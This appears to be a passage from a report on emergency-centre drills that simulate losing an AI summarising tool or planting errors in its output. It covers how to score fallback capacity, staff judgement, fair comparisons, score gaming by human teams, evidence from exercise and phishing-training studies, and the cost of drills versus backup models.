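The 38 per cent figure shows how much of the centre's capacity depends on the tool. A manager could reasonably use it to argue for a more reliable contract or a second supplier. But it is a poor measure of readiness because it falls whenever the AI improves. If a new version let officers handle 180 reports an hour, the 45 they handle unaided would be 25 per cent of the assisted level, even though they had become no worse at working alone.

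Comparing fallback capacity with the 120 reports an hour that officers could handle with AI exaggerates the drop the public would see. Only 80 reports arrive each hour, so when the tool fails, the number handled falls from 80 to 45.

The pre-AI figure of 75 per cent means that the centre has lost a quarter of its former manual capacity. That loss would justify investigating whether staff need practice or the centre has cut too many posts. But even the old capacity would not meet today's demand. If training brought the officers back to 60 reports an hour, another 20 an hour would still go unread. Managers who see only the 75 per cent figure could decide that three-quarters of the old level is good enough and think the centre fairly safe.

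The director deciding what to do in a storm needs the 56 per cent figure, because it shows how far the centre will fall behind without AI.

Whether 56 per cent is dangerous depends on which reports the officers read. Suppose 16 of the 80 reports are urgent. A team that quickly recognises and handles 15 of them has kept most of its essential capacity. If the officers read the reports in no particular order, they would reach only about nine urgent ones on average.

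The backlog grows for as long as the tool is missing:

backlog = (arrival rate − unaided rate) × duration = (80 − 45) × 4 hours = 140 reports.

Once the AI returns, the officers can handle 120 reports an hour. Since 80 new ones arrive each hour, they can clear 40 an hour from the backlog.

time to clear = backlog ÷ (assisted rate − arrival rate) = 140 ÷ (120 − 80) = 3.5 hours.

A four-hour loss therefore disrupts the centre for seven and a half hours. If the officers read everything in order of arrival, by the end of the fourth hour they would be opening reports an hour and 45 minutes old. By then, it could easily be too late to act on a request for a generator.

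The calculation is optimistic because it assumes officers reach their full manual speed at once. If they handled nothing for the first 20 minutes, another 15 reports would be waiting, and clearing the backlog would take nearly four hours. Recovery also slows if officers check the restored tool carefully, as they should. If checking slowed them to 100 reports an hour, they could clear only 20 old ones an hour, and a backlog of 140 would take seven hours. At 80 or below, the backlog would never shrink unless fewer reports arrived or more people helped.

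An emergency centre should not average the percentages into one readiness score. The 2022 paper compares three Locked Shields teams with similar totals but different strengths. Two had better uptime but let in more attacks than the third. The centre should likewise report its measures separately and set a minimum for each essential one, so that a quick changeover cannot compensate for missing the hospital.

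### Scoring responses to false output

When an inject plants errors in an AI tool's output, organisers have to score how staff treat the correct output as well as the errors. Otherwise, staff who distrust everything the tool produces will appear skilled at spotting errors.

Suppose two teams each review 100 AI outputs. Organisers have planted errors in 20, and the other 80 are true.

| | Team A | Team B |
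|---|---|---|
| False outputs rejected | 16 of 20 (80 per cent) | 19 of 20 (95 per cent) |
| True outputs rejected | 8 of 80 (10 per cent) | 48 of 80 (60 per cent) |
| Correct decisions | 88 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| Rejected outputs that were false | 16 of 24 (67 per cent) | 19 of 67 (28 per cent) |
| d-prime | About 2.1 | About 1.4 |

Team B rejected most of the good output, and most of its rejections were wrong. It would still score highest if organisers counted only the errors caught.

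Signal detection theory measures an officer's ability to tell true outputs from false ones separately from the officer's general willingness to reject outputs. It assumes that every output makes the officer somewhat suspicious. False outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the levels of suspicion overlap because some errors look convincing and some true statements look odd. The officer rejects any output that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion.

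The measure called *d-prime* is the distance between the average suspicion that false and true outputs arouse, counted in standard deviations:

d-prime = z(share of false outputs rejected) − z(share of true outputs rejected).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, a positive number above that and a negative number below it. For Team A, d-prime is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. For Team B, it is 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.4. A team that rejected true and false outputs at the same rate would score zero, however many errors it caught.

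Team A's higher d-prime means that it could catch as many errors as Team B while rejecting fewer true outputs. If Team A lowered its threshold for rejecting outputs until it also caught 19 of the 20 errors, the theory predicts that it would reject about 25 of the 80 true outputs, compared with the 48 that Team B rejected.

Team B's current behaviour may still be better in some settings. Team B caught three more errors than Team A but rejected 40 more true outputs. If officers need ten minutes to replace each rejected output by hand, those 40 would take more than six and a half hours. That extra work would not be worthwhile for routine road closures, but it might be if each missed error could send a generator to the wrong hospital. The two teams also need different training. Team A may only need to check the most dangerous items more cautiously, while Team B has to learn what distinguishes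 a false output from a true one.

Organisers can be confident that Team B rejects more good output, but twenty false outputs are too few to establish that it is worse at telling good output from bad. If Team B had missed one more false output, its d-prime would have fallen from 1.4 to about 1.0. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the teams runs from 0.5 in Team B's favour to 1.9 in Team A's. Organisers would need to plant more errors to settle the question. The d-prime formula gives no finite result when a team catches every error or never rejects a true output, so analysts usually add a half to each count of rejections and one to each total.

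A real summary contains many statements, so organisers should score individual statements where they can. Otherwise, an officer who rejects a whole summary because of an unfamiliar road name would get credit for catching a wrong hospital location that they never noticed.

### Scoring the reasoning

Time to notice and time to safe manual control both reward speed, which could encourage people to guess. The scorecard for the broadcast drill in TV Tech counters this by judging how a trainee reached a decision. Its four parts would also suit an emergency centre:

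| Part of the scorecard | What an observer in the ice-storm centre could look for |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Did the officer compare the summary with an original report or telephone the hospital? |
| Restraint | Did the officer hold back a generator until someone had confirmed the location? |
| Escalation | Did the officer tell the person who can stop the centre from using the summariser? |
| Restoration | Did someone check the tool's output before the team relied on it again? |

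An officer who confidently blames the summariser without checking may turn out to be right. Unlike a score based only on results, this scorecard would not reward that lucky guess.

But patience can become an excuse for doing nothing, so organisers should pair the scorecard with a deadline. If the hospital's generator has two hours of fuel, an officer who is still gathering evidence after three hours has failed. The scorecard also needs a clear scale, because observers may disagree about what counts as good evidence.

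### Making a fair comparison

To measure the effect of losing AI, organisers have to compare work done with and without it under otherwise similar conditions. If the assisted team gets a quiet afternoon and the unaided team gets the height of the storm, organisers can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to the tool.

They therefore need two matched scenarios, with the same number of reports, the same share of urgent ones, and a similar mix of clear and confusing messages. The teams cannot repeat one scenario, because they would remember where the failing hospital was. As with planted errors, several people who will not take part should try both versions first.

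The order of the sessions also affects the result. Suppose practice lets every team handle five more reports an hour in its second session. If all the teams start with AI, their unaided rate will appear as 50 an hour instead of 45, and the loss will look smaller than it is. Organisers can cancel out this effect, and any remaining difference between the scenarios, by randomly dividing the teams into four groups.

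| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storm X with AI | Storm Y without AI |
| 2 | Storm X without AI | Storm Y with AI |
| 3 | Storm Y with AI | Storm X without AI |
| 4 | Storm Y without AI | Storm X with AI |

Each storm and each position in the order appears equally often with and without AI. A team that has just worked by hand may still read the next AI summary more critically than usual, so the sessions should be some weeks apart.

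The design measures what the centre loses when the tool is withdrawn, but it cannot show how the centre performed before it adopted AI. A centre that has not yet introduced a summariser should run one of the scenarios now and keep the results, the number of staff on duty and the reports they used. These records will later be far more useful than a manager's memory of how fast people used to work.

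Testing one team is not enough, because organisers cannot tell whether its result is typical. Suppose four duty teams handle 38, 43, 47 and 52 reports an hour without AI. Their average is 45, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 54. The true average could therefore be from 44 to 68 per cent of demand, or from 59 to 91 per cent of the pre-AI baseline. If the centre's target were half of demand, or 40 reports an hour, organisers could not tell from this exercise whether its teams normally meet it. With 16 teams and the same spread, the interval would narrow to about 42 to 48.

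Few emergency centres have 16 duty teams, so several centres could use the same scenarios and pool their results, or one centre could repeat the exercise over several years. HSEEP recommends using targets as benchmarks to track progress, which works only if the task, the workload and the time limit stay the same. Even then, the interval covers only the variation between teams and does not show how they would cope with a different kind of disaster or a real one.

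Observers can distort a result as easily as the scenario can. HSEEP recommends choosing evaluators who know the work and training them in the evaluation forms, observation and data analysis. Where staff are short, its guidance lets one person both control and evaluate the exercise. This is risky for a withdrawal inject, because a controller busy sending the next message may miss the moment an officer notices the failure. If the centre cannot spare a separate observer, it should at least record the room's conversations and use the recordings and computer logs to work out the times afterwards.

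Before the exercise, the observers should all score the same sample briefings and discuss their disagreements. During the exercise, two of them should independently grade at least some of the same work. Even high agreement between them can be largely due to chance. If each observer calls 90 per cent of briefings adequate, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance alone, so agreement of 85 per cent would be little better than guessing.

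Observers may also mark a briefing down because they know its author had no AI. To reduce this bias, someone who is not grading can retype all the briefings in the same format and remove the names and times. The observers then compare each briefing with a list of the scenario's true facts. Some differences in style will remain.

### Gaming the score

Participants in Locked Shields have found ways to earn points without keeping their services working. Pihelgas reports that some blue teams set up dummy services that answered the automatic checks but did nothing useful. Others replaced working websites with static copies that looked normal but were no longer connected to the database.

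The organisers responded with deeper checks. On a simulated online shop, a program could log in, put items in the basket, pay, and confirm that the order had been saved. The scoring system also changed its network addresses every five to ten minutes and ran checks at varying intervals of 40 to 55 seconds. Otherwise, a team might recognise it and let it in while blocking everyone else. People posing as ordinary users also test the services, and teams caught cheating can lose points.

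In an exercise that withdraws AI, officers who ticked reports off without reading them would make the number handled look excellent, much as a dummy service would. To check for this, an observer can choose 20 supposedly handled reports at random and find out what the officer did with each. If officers had ticked off one report in ten without reading it, the sample would contain at least one such report about 88 per cent of the time.

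Rehearsing for a known exercise date is harder to judge. Practising manual work is one of the purposes of an exercise, and a team that keeps practising has improved. But if officers rehearse hard for a week and then stop, their result will reflect that week's preparation rather than their usual capacity. Avoiding the AI summariser for a fortnight beforehand creates a similar problem, because staff regain some skill and background knowledge that they would lack in a sudden failure.

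Organisers can check the tool's usage logs for the previous two months for signs that staff prepared for the exercise. If a shift normally asks for 40 summaries and the number falls to 15 just before the exercise, the report should mention it. A second, shorter test a few months later, without telling staff the exact date, would show whether the preparation had a lasting effect. Choosing the shift at random stops a manager from putting all the most experienced staff on duty that day.

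People can raise a percentage by lowering its denominator. In the worked example, a team that deliberately handled only 90 reports an hour with AI would raise its score against the assisted level from 38 to 50 per cent. If managers chose a bad month as the pre-AI baseline and recorded 50 reports an hour instead of 60, the same unaided work would score 90 per cent of the baseline instead of 75. Share of demand met is harder to manipulate this way because exercise control decides how many reports arrive. Managers could still redefine some reports as non-essential after a poor result, so the organisers should agree on what counts as essential before the exercise starts.

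In false-output exercises, counting rejected true outputs against a team removes most of the reward for rejecting everything. Organisers should also deduct points for the time the team spends replacing good output, or rejection will seem to have no downside.

Participants reasonably want clear rules. In feedback on Locked Shields in 2022, those who mentioned scoring mostly asked for more transparency and better explanations of their marks. But the 2022 paper argues that organisers need to conceal some details to be able to respond to unexpected tactics. In exercises that withdraw AI tools, a reasonable compromise is to publish the measures and their definitions in advance but keep secret the time of the failure, the planted errors and which reports will be sampled.

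Rankings make it more tempting to game the scores, and organisers may not be able to prevent teams from ranking themselves. In 2021, the organisers of Locked Shields tried to give teams individual feedback without a general ranking, but most blue teams posted their totals in the exercise chat, which made it possible to work out the ranking anyway. Agencies in a joint exercise might do the same. Organisers can reduce the damage by giving each agency a separate score for each measure instead of a total, and by keeping the results out of decisions about budgets and promotions.

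## Whether exercises improve readiness and what they cost

An exercise improves an emergency centre's readiness only if participants learn something that lasts or the centre fixes the weaknesses it finds. Measuring fallback capacity accurately is not enough. Learning and fixing weaknesses both take staff time that the centre could spend on something else, such as setting up a backup model.

### What studies of emergency exercises have measured

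Most studies of emergency exercises collect participants' opinions of the exercises. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after a tabletop exercise, more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a health emergency. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, most of which relied at least partly on participants' feedback. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The reviewers call the effect of exercises on performance in real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research. They were looking for advice on design and left out studies that reported only outcomes, so their review does not cover all the evidence. But *Systematic review on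 the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, which covers 29 papers and favours exercises, also calls for more rigorous evaluation.

Gains in confidence after an exercise are hard to interpret. *Preparing clinicians for practice* reviewed 23 papers on simulated on-call shifts for medical students and new doctors. All reported that participants felt more confident or better prepared immediately afterwards. In one study, participants' confidence was lower six months later, when they were working as doctors. They may have forgotten what they learned, or real shifts may have given them a more accurate view of their ability. Neither rating measures how well they treated patients.

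Two months before the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, local health services held a tabletop exercise for 108 people and a real-time exercise with 187 simulated casualties. Both used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed staff who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks. They interviewed 21 people and received 86 survey replies, 79 of them about Manchester. Those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared, and staff described following the plan they had practised and helping colleagues who had not.

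Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. Their main measures were people's opinions of their training, roles and performance. They did not compare how quickly patients reached hospital, or how many survived, with and without the exercises. The accounts are still more informative than a form filled in at the end of an exercise, because these staff had since used what they practised.

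Better evidence comes from repeating an exercise and scoring what people do. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four Swiss hospital pharmacies each took part in two exercises at least four months apart. Staff completed 69 per cent of the expected actions in the first and 84 per cent in the second. The time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved its existing plan.

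Some of that improvement may have come from familiarity with the exercise. All four pharmacies did both exercises, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. *Training Nurses for Disasters* describes a smaller comparison that did have two groups. Forty nursing students prepared for a bioterrorist attack through either simulation or ordinary workshops. Both groups improved, but the simulation group retained more knowledge and had better practical skills.

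Participants may also be poor judges of what an exercise has exposed. In the international exercises described in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, participants rated the identification of key gaps lowest. Organisers who withdraw AI tools during an exercise should therefore rely on timings and completed work, and use participants' opinions mainly to explain those results.

### What phishing tests suggest about reliance drills

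No trial of reliance drills has been published. The closest tested practice is the phishing simulation, in which employees who click the link in a fake email usually see a training page, although Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel is imperfect. Researchers have tested these simulations on tens of thousands of employees, with discouraging results.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. Over eight monthly campaigns in 2023, staff received simulated phishing emails drawn from a set of ten. The researchers assigned people to one of four types of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked.

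On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as which email people received, the odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of all employees clicked at least once.

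The training may still have helped some of the people who saw it, despite the small average effect. That average includes people in the training groups who had never clicked and so had never seen a training page, which dilutes the result. Those who did click rarely paid attention. Half of the training sessions lasted ten seconds or less, and staff completed only 24 per cent. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but did not finish it. More careful people may have been more likely to finish, but finishing a static page brought no such benefit, which is some evidence that the interactive lesson itself helped.

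Other workplaces have had similar results. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm and found that training had no significant effect on how often they clicked on or reported phishing emails. Click rates rose from 7 per cent for emails that were easy to recognise as phishing to 15 per cent for those that were hard. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training helped mainly by reminding people of the threat, since few read the training material. If planted AI errors work the same way, a short monthly reminder might do more than sending an officer on a course.

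Drills can also make people less careful. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns of fake emails among 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and seeing the training page itself raised the chance of clicking next time by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

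A mistake without consequences may embolden people, though this effect largely disappeared when the training page focused on emotions or mental shortcuts, or encouraged staff to report suspicious messages. The employees were not randomly assigned to click, so this evidence is weaker than that from the San Diego trial. It still suggests a risk for reliance drills. An officer who sends a false hospital location and learns that exercise control stopped the message may conclude that somebody will always catch such mistakes. The debrief should explain where the generator would have gone and whom the officer should tell next time.

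These results apply only partly to false-output injects. An employee can safely ignore most suspicious emails, but an officer who doubts an AI summary has to open the original reports and write a replacement. That extra work could make a drill less effective than phishing training, although a personal debrief could work better than a training web page that most people close.

The results provide very little evidence about withdrawal injects. In San Diego, only people who made a mistake received training, and most spent only seconds on it. But when exercise control removes the AI summariser for two hours, everyone on the team has to practise the manual work.

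In phishing research, the difference in how often people fall for two emails can be many times larger than the effect of training. Similarly, a fall in missed errors from one year's drill to the next is weak evidence of improvement unless the errors in both drills were equally hard to find. Testing some officers who have not yet done the drill would make the comparison stronger.

### Acting on the findings

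Even an exercise that teaches participants nothing can be worthwhile if the organisation fixes the weaknesses it exposes. Organisations often fail to do this. Skryabina and colleagues note that health exercises and real incidents keep producing the same lessons, which suggests that many of those lessons never lead to changes.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar problem at FEMA. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) reported that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29 per cent of disasters from 2017 through 2019 and had no formal system for tracking whether anyone had made the corrections. These reviews concerned real disasters, which presumably create more pressure to learn than exercises do.

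In January 2022, FEMA issued guidance on which reviews to prioritise, how long they should take and when to share them. In June 2022, it launched its Issue Resolution System, a database for recording problems and tracking the agency's efforts to fix them. GAO closed its recommendations as implemented, saying the system should let staff track improvements if they fully use it. GAO describes the system as the official record for major declared disasters and does not mention exercises.

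It is still unclear whether national exercises improve readiness. FEMA runs a National Level Exercise every two years with thousands of people from governments and companies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) reports that the results are not public and warns that the benefits may be lost without greater accountability for acting on the results. Other federal departments also run large exercises, but they are not required to coordinate them with FEMA's or combine the findings. If energy officials discover a weakness in an AI service, health officials who use the same service might therefore never learn of it.

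The current National Level Exercise, which began in April 2026 and will end in 2027, simulates a series of cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could evaluate the exercise's findings, track the corrections and provide money specifically for them. Dedicated money matters because staff have to make the corrections alongside their normal work. FEMA may have less capacity for this work, since GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) warns that staff cuts and a lack of planning may affect the agency's readiness.

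A corrective action is much more likely to lead somewhere if it names an owner, a deadline and a retest. "Improve awareness of manual procedures" has none of these, and nobody could say when it was finished. The ice-storm centre might instead write:

| Part | Entry in the improvement plan |
|---|---|
| Problem | The night team took 70 minutes to begin ranking reports by hand because nobody could find the procedure |
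| Correction | Write a one-page procedure and keep a printed copy at every desk |
| Owner | The night supervisor, with 20 hours of staff time |
| Deadline | 31 October, before the first winter storms |
| Retest | In November, withdraw the summariser from a different night team, which should begin ranking reports within 15 minutes |

The owner should be one person with the authority and time to make the correction. A committee can advise, but its members may each expect somebody else to do the work. The deadline should depend on when the hazard is likely to occur, so a procedure needed in January should not be due in March. If the owner misses the deadline, the director should decide whether to provide more help or accept the risk for another winter.

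The action stays open until a different team passes the retest with the same workload and definitions as before, because the first team will remember the exercise. A printed page shows that the supervisor wrote it, but officers may still find it confusing.

### Manual skill, backup models or reduced service

People who agree that an organisation needs a fallback can disagree about what it should be. Some want staff to keep practising the work that AI now does, because the skill is useful whichever supplier fails. Others argue that people cannot match the volume AI handles, so the money should go to a second provider, a model that runs on the organisation's own computers, or a plan for dropping less urgent services.

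The argument about volume is hard to dismiss. In the earlier example, the centre's four remaining officers could read 48 reports an hour when out of practice and 60 when fully trained. If 200 arrive in an hour, training raises the share they can read from 24 to 30 per cent. A backup model that summarised all 200 would help much more, provided it worked.

Phishing research offers some support for spending on technology. Ho and colleagues conclude that training is unlikely to be as good an investment as technical protections, such as hardware security keys and password managers that fill in passwords only on the correct website. However, a security key can protect an account even after an employee has been fooled, whereas a second AI provider is less dependable because it may share a cloud service with the first and fail at the same time.

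Each option suits some failures better than others:

| Option | One provider fails for two hours | One provider is suspended for three weeks | Several providers fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Helps if staff start quickly | Staff tire and the backlog grows | Still possible |
| Second provider | Works if staff can switch quickly | Works if the suspension does not cover it and it has spare capacity | May be down too |
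| Locally run model | Works if it is ready to use | Works if someone can maintain it | Works while the centre has power and reports arrive |
| Reduced service | Most postponed work can wait | Some postponed work becomes urgent | Frees staff for the most important tasks |

The local model looks best in the table, but the table leaves out its drawbacks. The centre has to buy suitable computers, keep the software secure and employ someone who can repair it during a storm. A model small enough for those computers may also write worse summaries. If an intruder has altered the incoming reports, a local model will summarise the false information just as the main one would.

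Dropping less urgent services takes little preparation, but somebody still has to decide what to drop. Reducing the workload this way also makes manual skill more valuable. If the centre asks shelters and utilities to report only emergencies and important changes, and reports fall from 200 an hour to 80, four unpractised officers can read 60 per cent of them and four trained officers 75 per cent. Training then raises the share read by 15 percentage points, compared with 6 at 200 reports an hour.

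Exercises could settle much of this disagreement for a particular organisation. The centre can run matched versions of the storm with each fallback in turn and compare how many urgent reports reach the director in time. The reasons for failure matter as much as the totals. If officers rank reports correctly but never open most of them, more training will not help much, and the centre should reduce the number of reports or buy a backup. If they open the report about the failing hospital but rank it last, they need practice.

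Exercises should also test the backup provider separately. If officers can switch to it within five minutes and its summaries are accurate, switching is probably the best response to a short outage. A second test should cut off any cloud service that both providers share.

Organisers can test reduced service by stopping the services on the list and measuring how long harm takes to appear. A shelter notice might safely wait two hours but not two days. The test may show that the centre can drop fewer services than managers assumed, which would strengthen the case for a backup.

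The ice-storm centre could sensibly start with a second provider for ordinary outages. If everything fails, it would reduce service and rely on staff with enough manual skill to handle the urgent reports. Officers need some of that skill even with a backup, because they have to check its summaries and choose which work to postpone. How much more practice the centre should pay for depends on the likely harm.

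### When a drill pays for itself

Suppose an annual drill costs 400 staff-hours. Twenty people might take part for eight hours, which uses 160, and the other 240 would go on planning, observation and the report. If the chance of a serious AI loss is 5 per cent a year, the drill breaks even when:

saving per event = yearly cost ÷ yearly chance = 400 ÷ 0.05 = 8,000 staff-hours.

Over 20 years, the centre would spend 8,000 hours on drills and face one serious loss on average. To break even, the drills would have to save 8,000 hours on that one event, roughly what four full-time employees work in a year. The saving can include avoided harm to the public as well as staff time, if managers are willing to convert that harm into hours. There is a 36 per cent chance that no serious loss happens in those 20 years, in which case the drills would produce no such saving.

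The result is very sensitive to the 5 per cent:

| Chance of a serious loss each year | Average time between events | Saving needed per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 100 years | 40,000 staff-hours |
| 2 per cent | 50 years | 20,000 |
| 5 per cent | 20 years | 8,000 |
| 10 per cent | 10 years | 4,000 |
| 20 per cent | 5 years | 2,000 |

If the yearly chance of losing AI during a disaster is halved, the drill must save twice as many hours. Nobody has good figures for this chance, because it depends on how often AI fails during disasters, not just on how often it fails overall. Suppose a major storm comes once every four years, and the centre has a one-in-five chance of losing its AI for long enough to matter during each storm. The yearly chance is then 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 per cent. If storms do little to cause AI failures and the chance is only one in 50 per storm, the yearly figure falls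 to 0.5 per cent and the drill must save 80,000 hours. Managers should find out whether a storm could cut the centre's power or internet connection before they argue about the value of drills.

The drill will also prevent only part of the harm. In San Diego, phishing training lowered the odds of a click by about a tenth. If a drill reduced the hours lost to an AI failure by a tenth, it would break even at a 5 per cent chance of failure only if the failure would otherwise take up 80,000 hours. In the Swiss pharmacies, the share of expected actions that staff failed to complete fell by about half, from 31 to 16 per cent. If a drill halved the hours lost, the break-even figure would fall to 16,000 hours. Neither study measured the hours lost to an AI failure, so these figures show only how much the break-even point depends on the drill's effectiveness.

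Managers should also count the time spent on corrective actions. If these take another 200 hours a year, the break-even saving at 5 per cent rises to 12,000 hours. But they may also save some time in ordinary weeks, for example if a clearer procedure helps new staff learn the job. A centre that is unsure of the risk can start with a smaller drill, in which two officers write a briefing by hand from old reports. If that takes 40 hours a year including preparation, it needs to save only 800 hours per event to break even at 5 per cent.

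The same calculation works for a backup model. If a backup costs the equivalent of 1,000 staff-hours a year and the annual chance of a serious loss is 5 per cent, it must save 20,000 hours per serious loss to break even. Any hours it saves in ordinary outages lower that threshold. When deciding whether to pay for a drill, a centre that already has a reliable backup should count only the losses the backup would not cover.
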